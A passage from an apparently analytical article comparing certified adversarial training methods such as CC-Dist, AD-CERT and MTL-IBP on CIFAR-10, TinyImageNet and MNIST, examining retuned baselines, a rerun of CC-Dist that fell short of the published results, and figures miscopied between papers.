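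| AD-CERT, TinyImageNet | 40.06 / 28.19 | CC-Dist, 43.78 / 27.88 | MTL-IBP, 39.75 / 30.67 | reverses |

CC-Dist holds up best on TinyImageNet, where it has 1.76 points more natural accuracy than the retuned SABR network and about the same certified accuracy. But it no longer leads on both measures, because the retuned MTL-IBP network has 3.06 points more certified accuracy. Nobody has independently retuned the baselines for downscaled ImageNet, so CC-Dist's gains there can only be judged against De Palma's own rerun of them.

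AD-CERT's lead on TinyImageNet probably came from settings that also help MTL-IBP. AD-CERT's developers improved their results by lowering α and attacking over a larger radius, then compared them with a *CTBENCH* network trained without either change. MTL-IBP also improved on TinyImageNet without a teacher, and Kaulen and colleagues name a smaller α and larger radii as the most important changes behind that improvement.

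At 8/255, AD-CERT's developers also report a three-seed average of 35.78%. This is 0.73 points above CC-Dist's six-run average, a larger lead than in the single-run comparison. It is also 0.46 points above the best three-seed average in *CTBENCH*, but that gap is slightly too small to rule out chance when comparing three-seed averages.

These comparisons now favour the baselines. Kaulen's team ran 300 trials per method and chose the best by test-image scores, while De Palma reused older values of α on CIFAR-10. The shrunken leads therefore don't show that teachers are useless. De Palma's reruns show that a teacher helps at fixed settings, but they don't test whether it still helps after the baseline has been tuned thoroughly. Running the same search for CC-Dist and AD-CERT would answer that, though it would take hundreds of GPU-hours per method even on CIFAR-10.

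The baselines could also improve further, since Kaulen and colleagues found that their search kept improving throughout its budget.

### A rerun that fell short

The largest gain that AD-CERT's developers report is 5.40 points of certified accuracy over CC-Dist at 2/255. It comes from their rerun of CC-Dist, which had the same teacher, library and verifier as AD-CERT. This is the right kind of experiment, but the rerun did not reproduce De Palma's results (natural / certified accuracy, in percent):

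| Dataset and radius | CC-Dist, De Palma's average | CC-Dist, rerun | AD-CERT, same setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 81.04 / 59.80 | 79.21 / 65.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 53.49 / 35.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 43.79 / 23.57 | 41.38 / 27.68 |

At the two small radii, the rerun's certified accuracy is 4.63 and 4.04 points below De Palma's average, and these gaps are far too large to come from seed variation. At 2/255, AD-CERT leads the rerun by 5.40 points but De Palma's average by only 0.77.

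The rerun network at 2/255 is almost as robust to attacks as De Palma's networks, with an adversarial accuracy of 69.97% compared with 70.62%, so most of the loss is in images that resist attack but were not proved robust. The cause could be the training, since the teacher and the handling of batch normalisation differed, or the verifier, since the rerun allowed 400 seconds for branch and bound and De Palma allowed 600. De Palma released sample CC-Dist networks, and running α,β-CROWN on them would distinguish between the two explanations without new training.

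On TinyImageNet, the rerun also gave the ordinary loss a weight of 0.3, which De Palma's version does not use after the first epoch. AD-CERT's developers acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. The 5.40 points should not count as AD-CERT's advantage until someone reproduces the published CC-Dist result in the developers' setup.

### Figures that change when copied

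Copying can also introduce mistakes. *CTBENCH* gives SABR's published certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 as 93.40%, while Kaulen and colleagues give it as 92.98%. The original paper, *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), gives 93.40% in two tables. It also lists 92.98%, but for CROWN-IBP, two rows above SABR. Kaulen and colleagues list SABR's natural accuracy correctly, so they probably took the certified accuracy from the wrong row.

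The mistake makes their own SABR network, at 93.43%, appear to improve on the original by 0.45 points instead of 0.03. It doesn't change their conclusions, because they treat any difference below 0.5 points as a tie.

De Palma's comparison table has a similar error. It lists a CROWN-IBP network from *CTBENCH* at 2/255 with 67.60% natural and 53.97% certified accuracy, but that network's certified accuracy is 57.11%. The 53.97% figure is an older result from the literature, for a network with 71.52% natural accuracy. The row therefore understates the baseline's certified accuracy by 3.14 points. This does not affect the claim for CC-Dist, which is far ahead of both results, but anyone who used the row as a baseline for a new version of CROWN-IBP would overstate the improvement by about three points.
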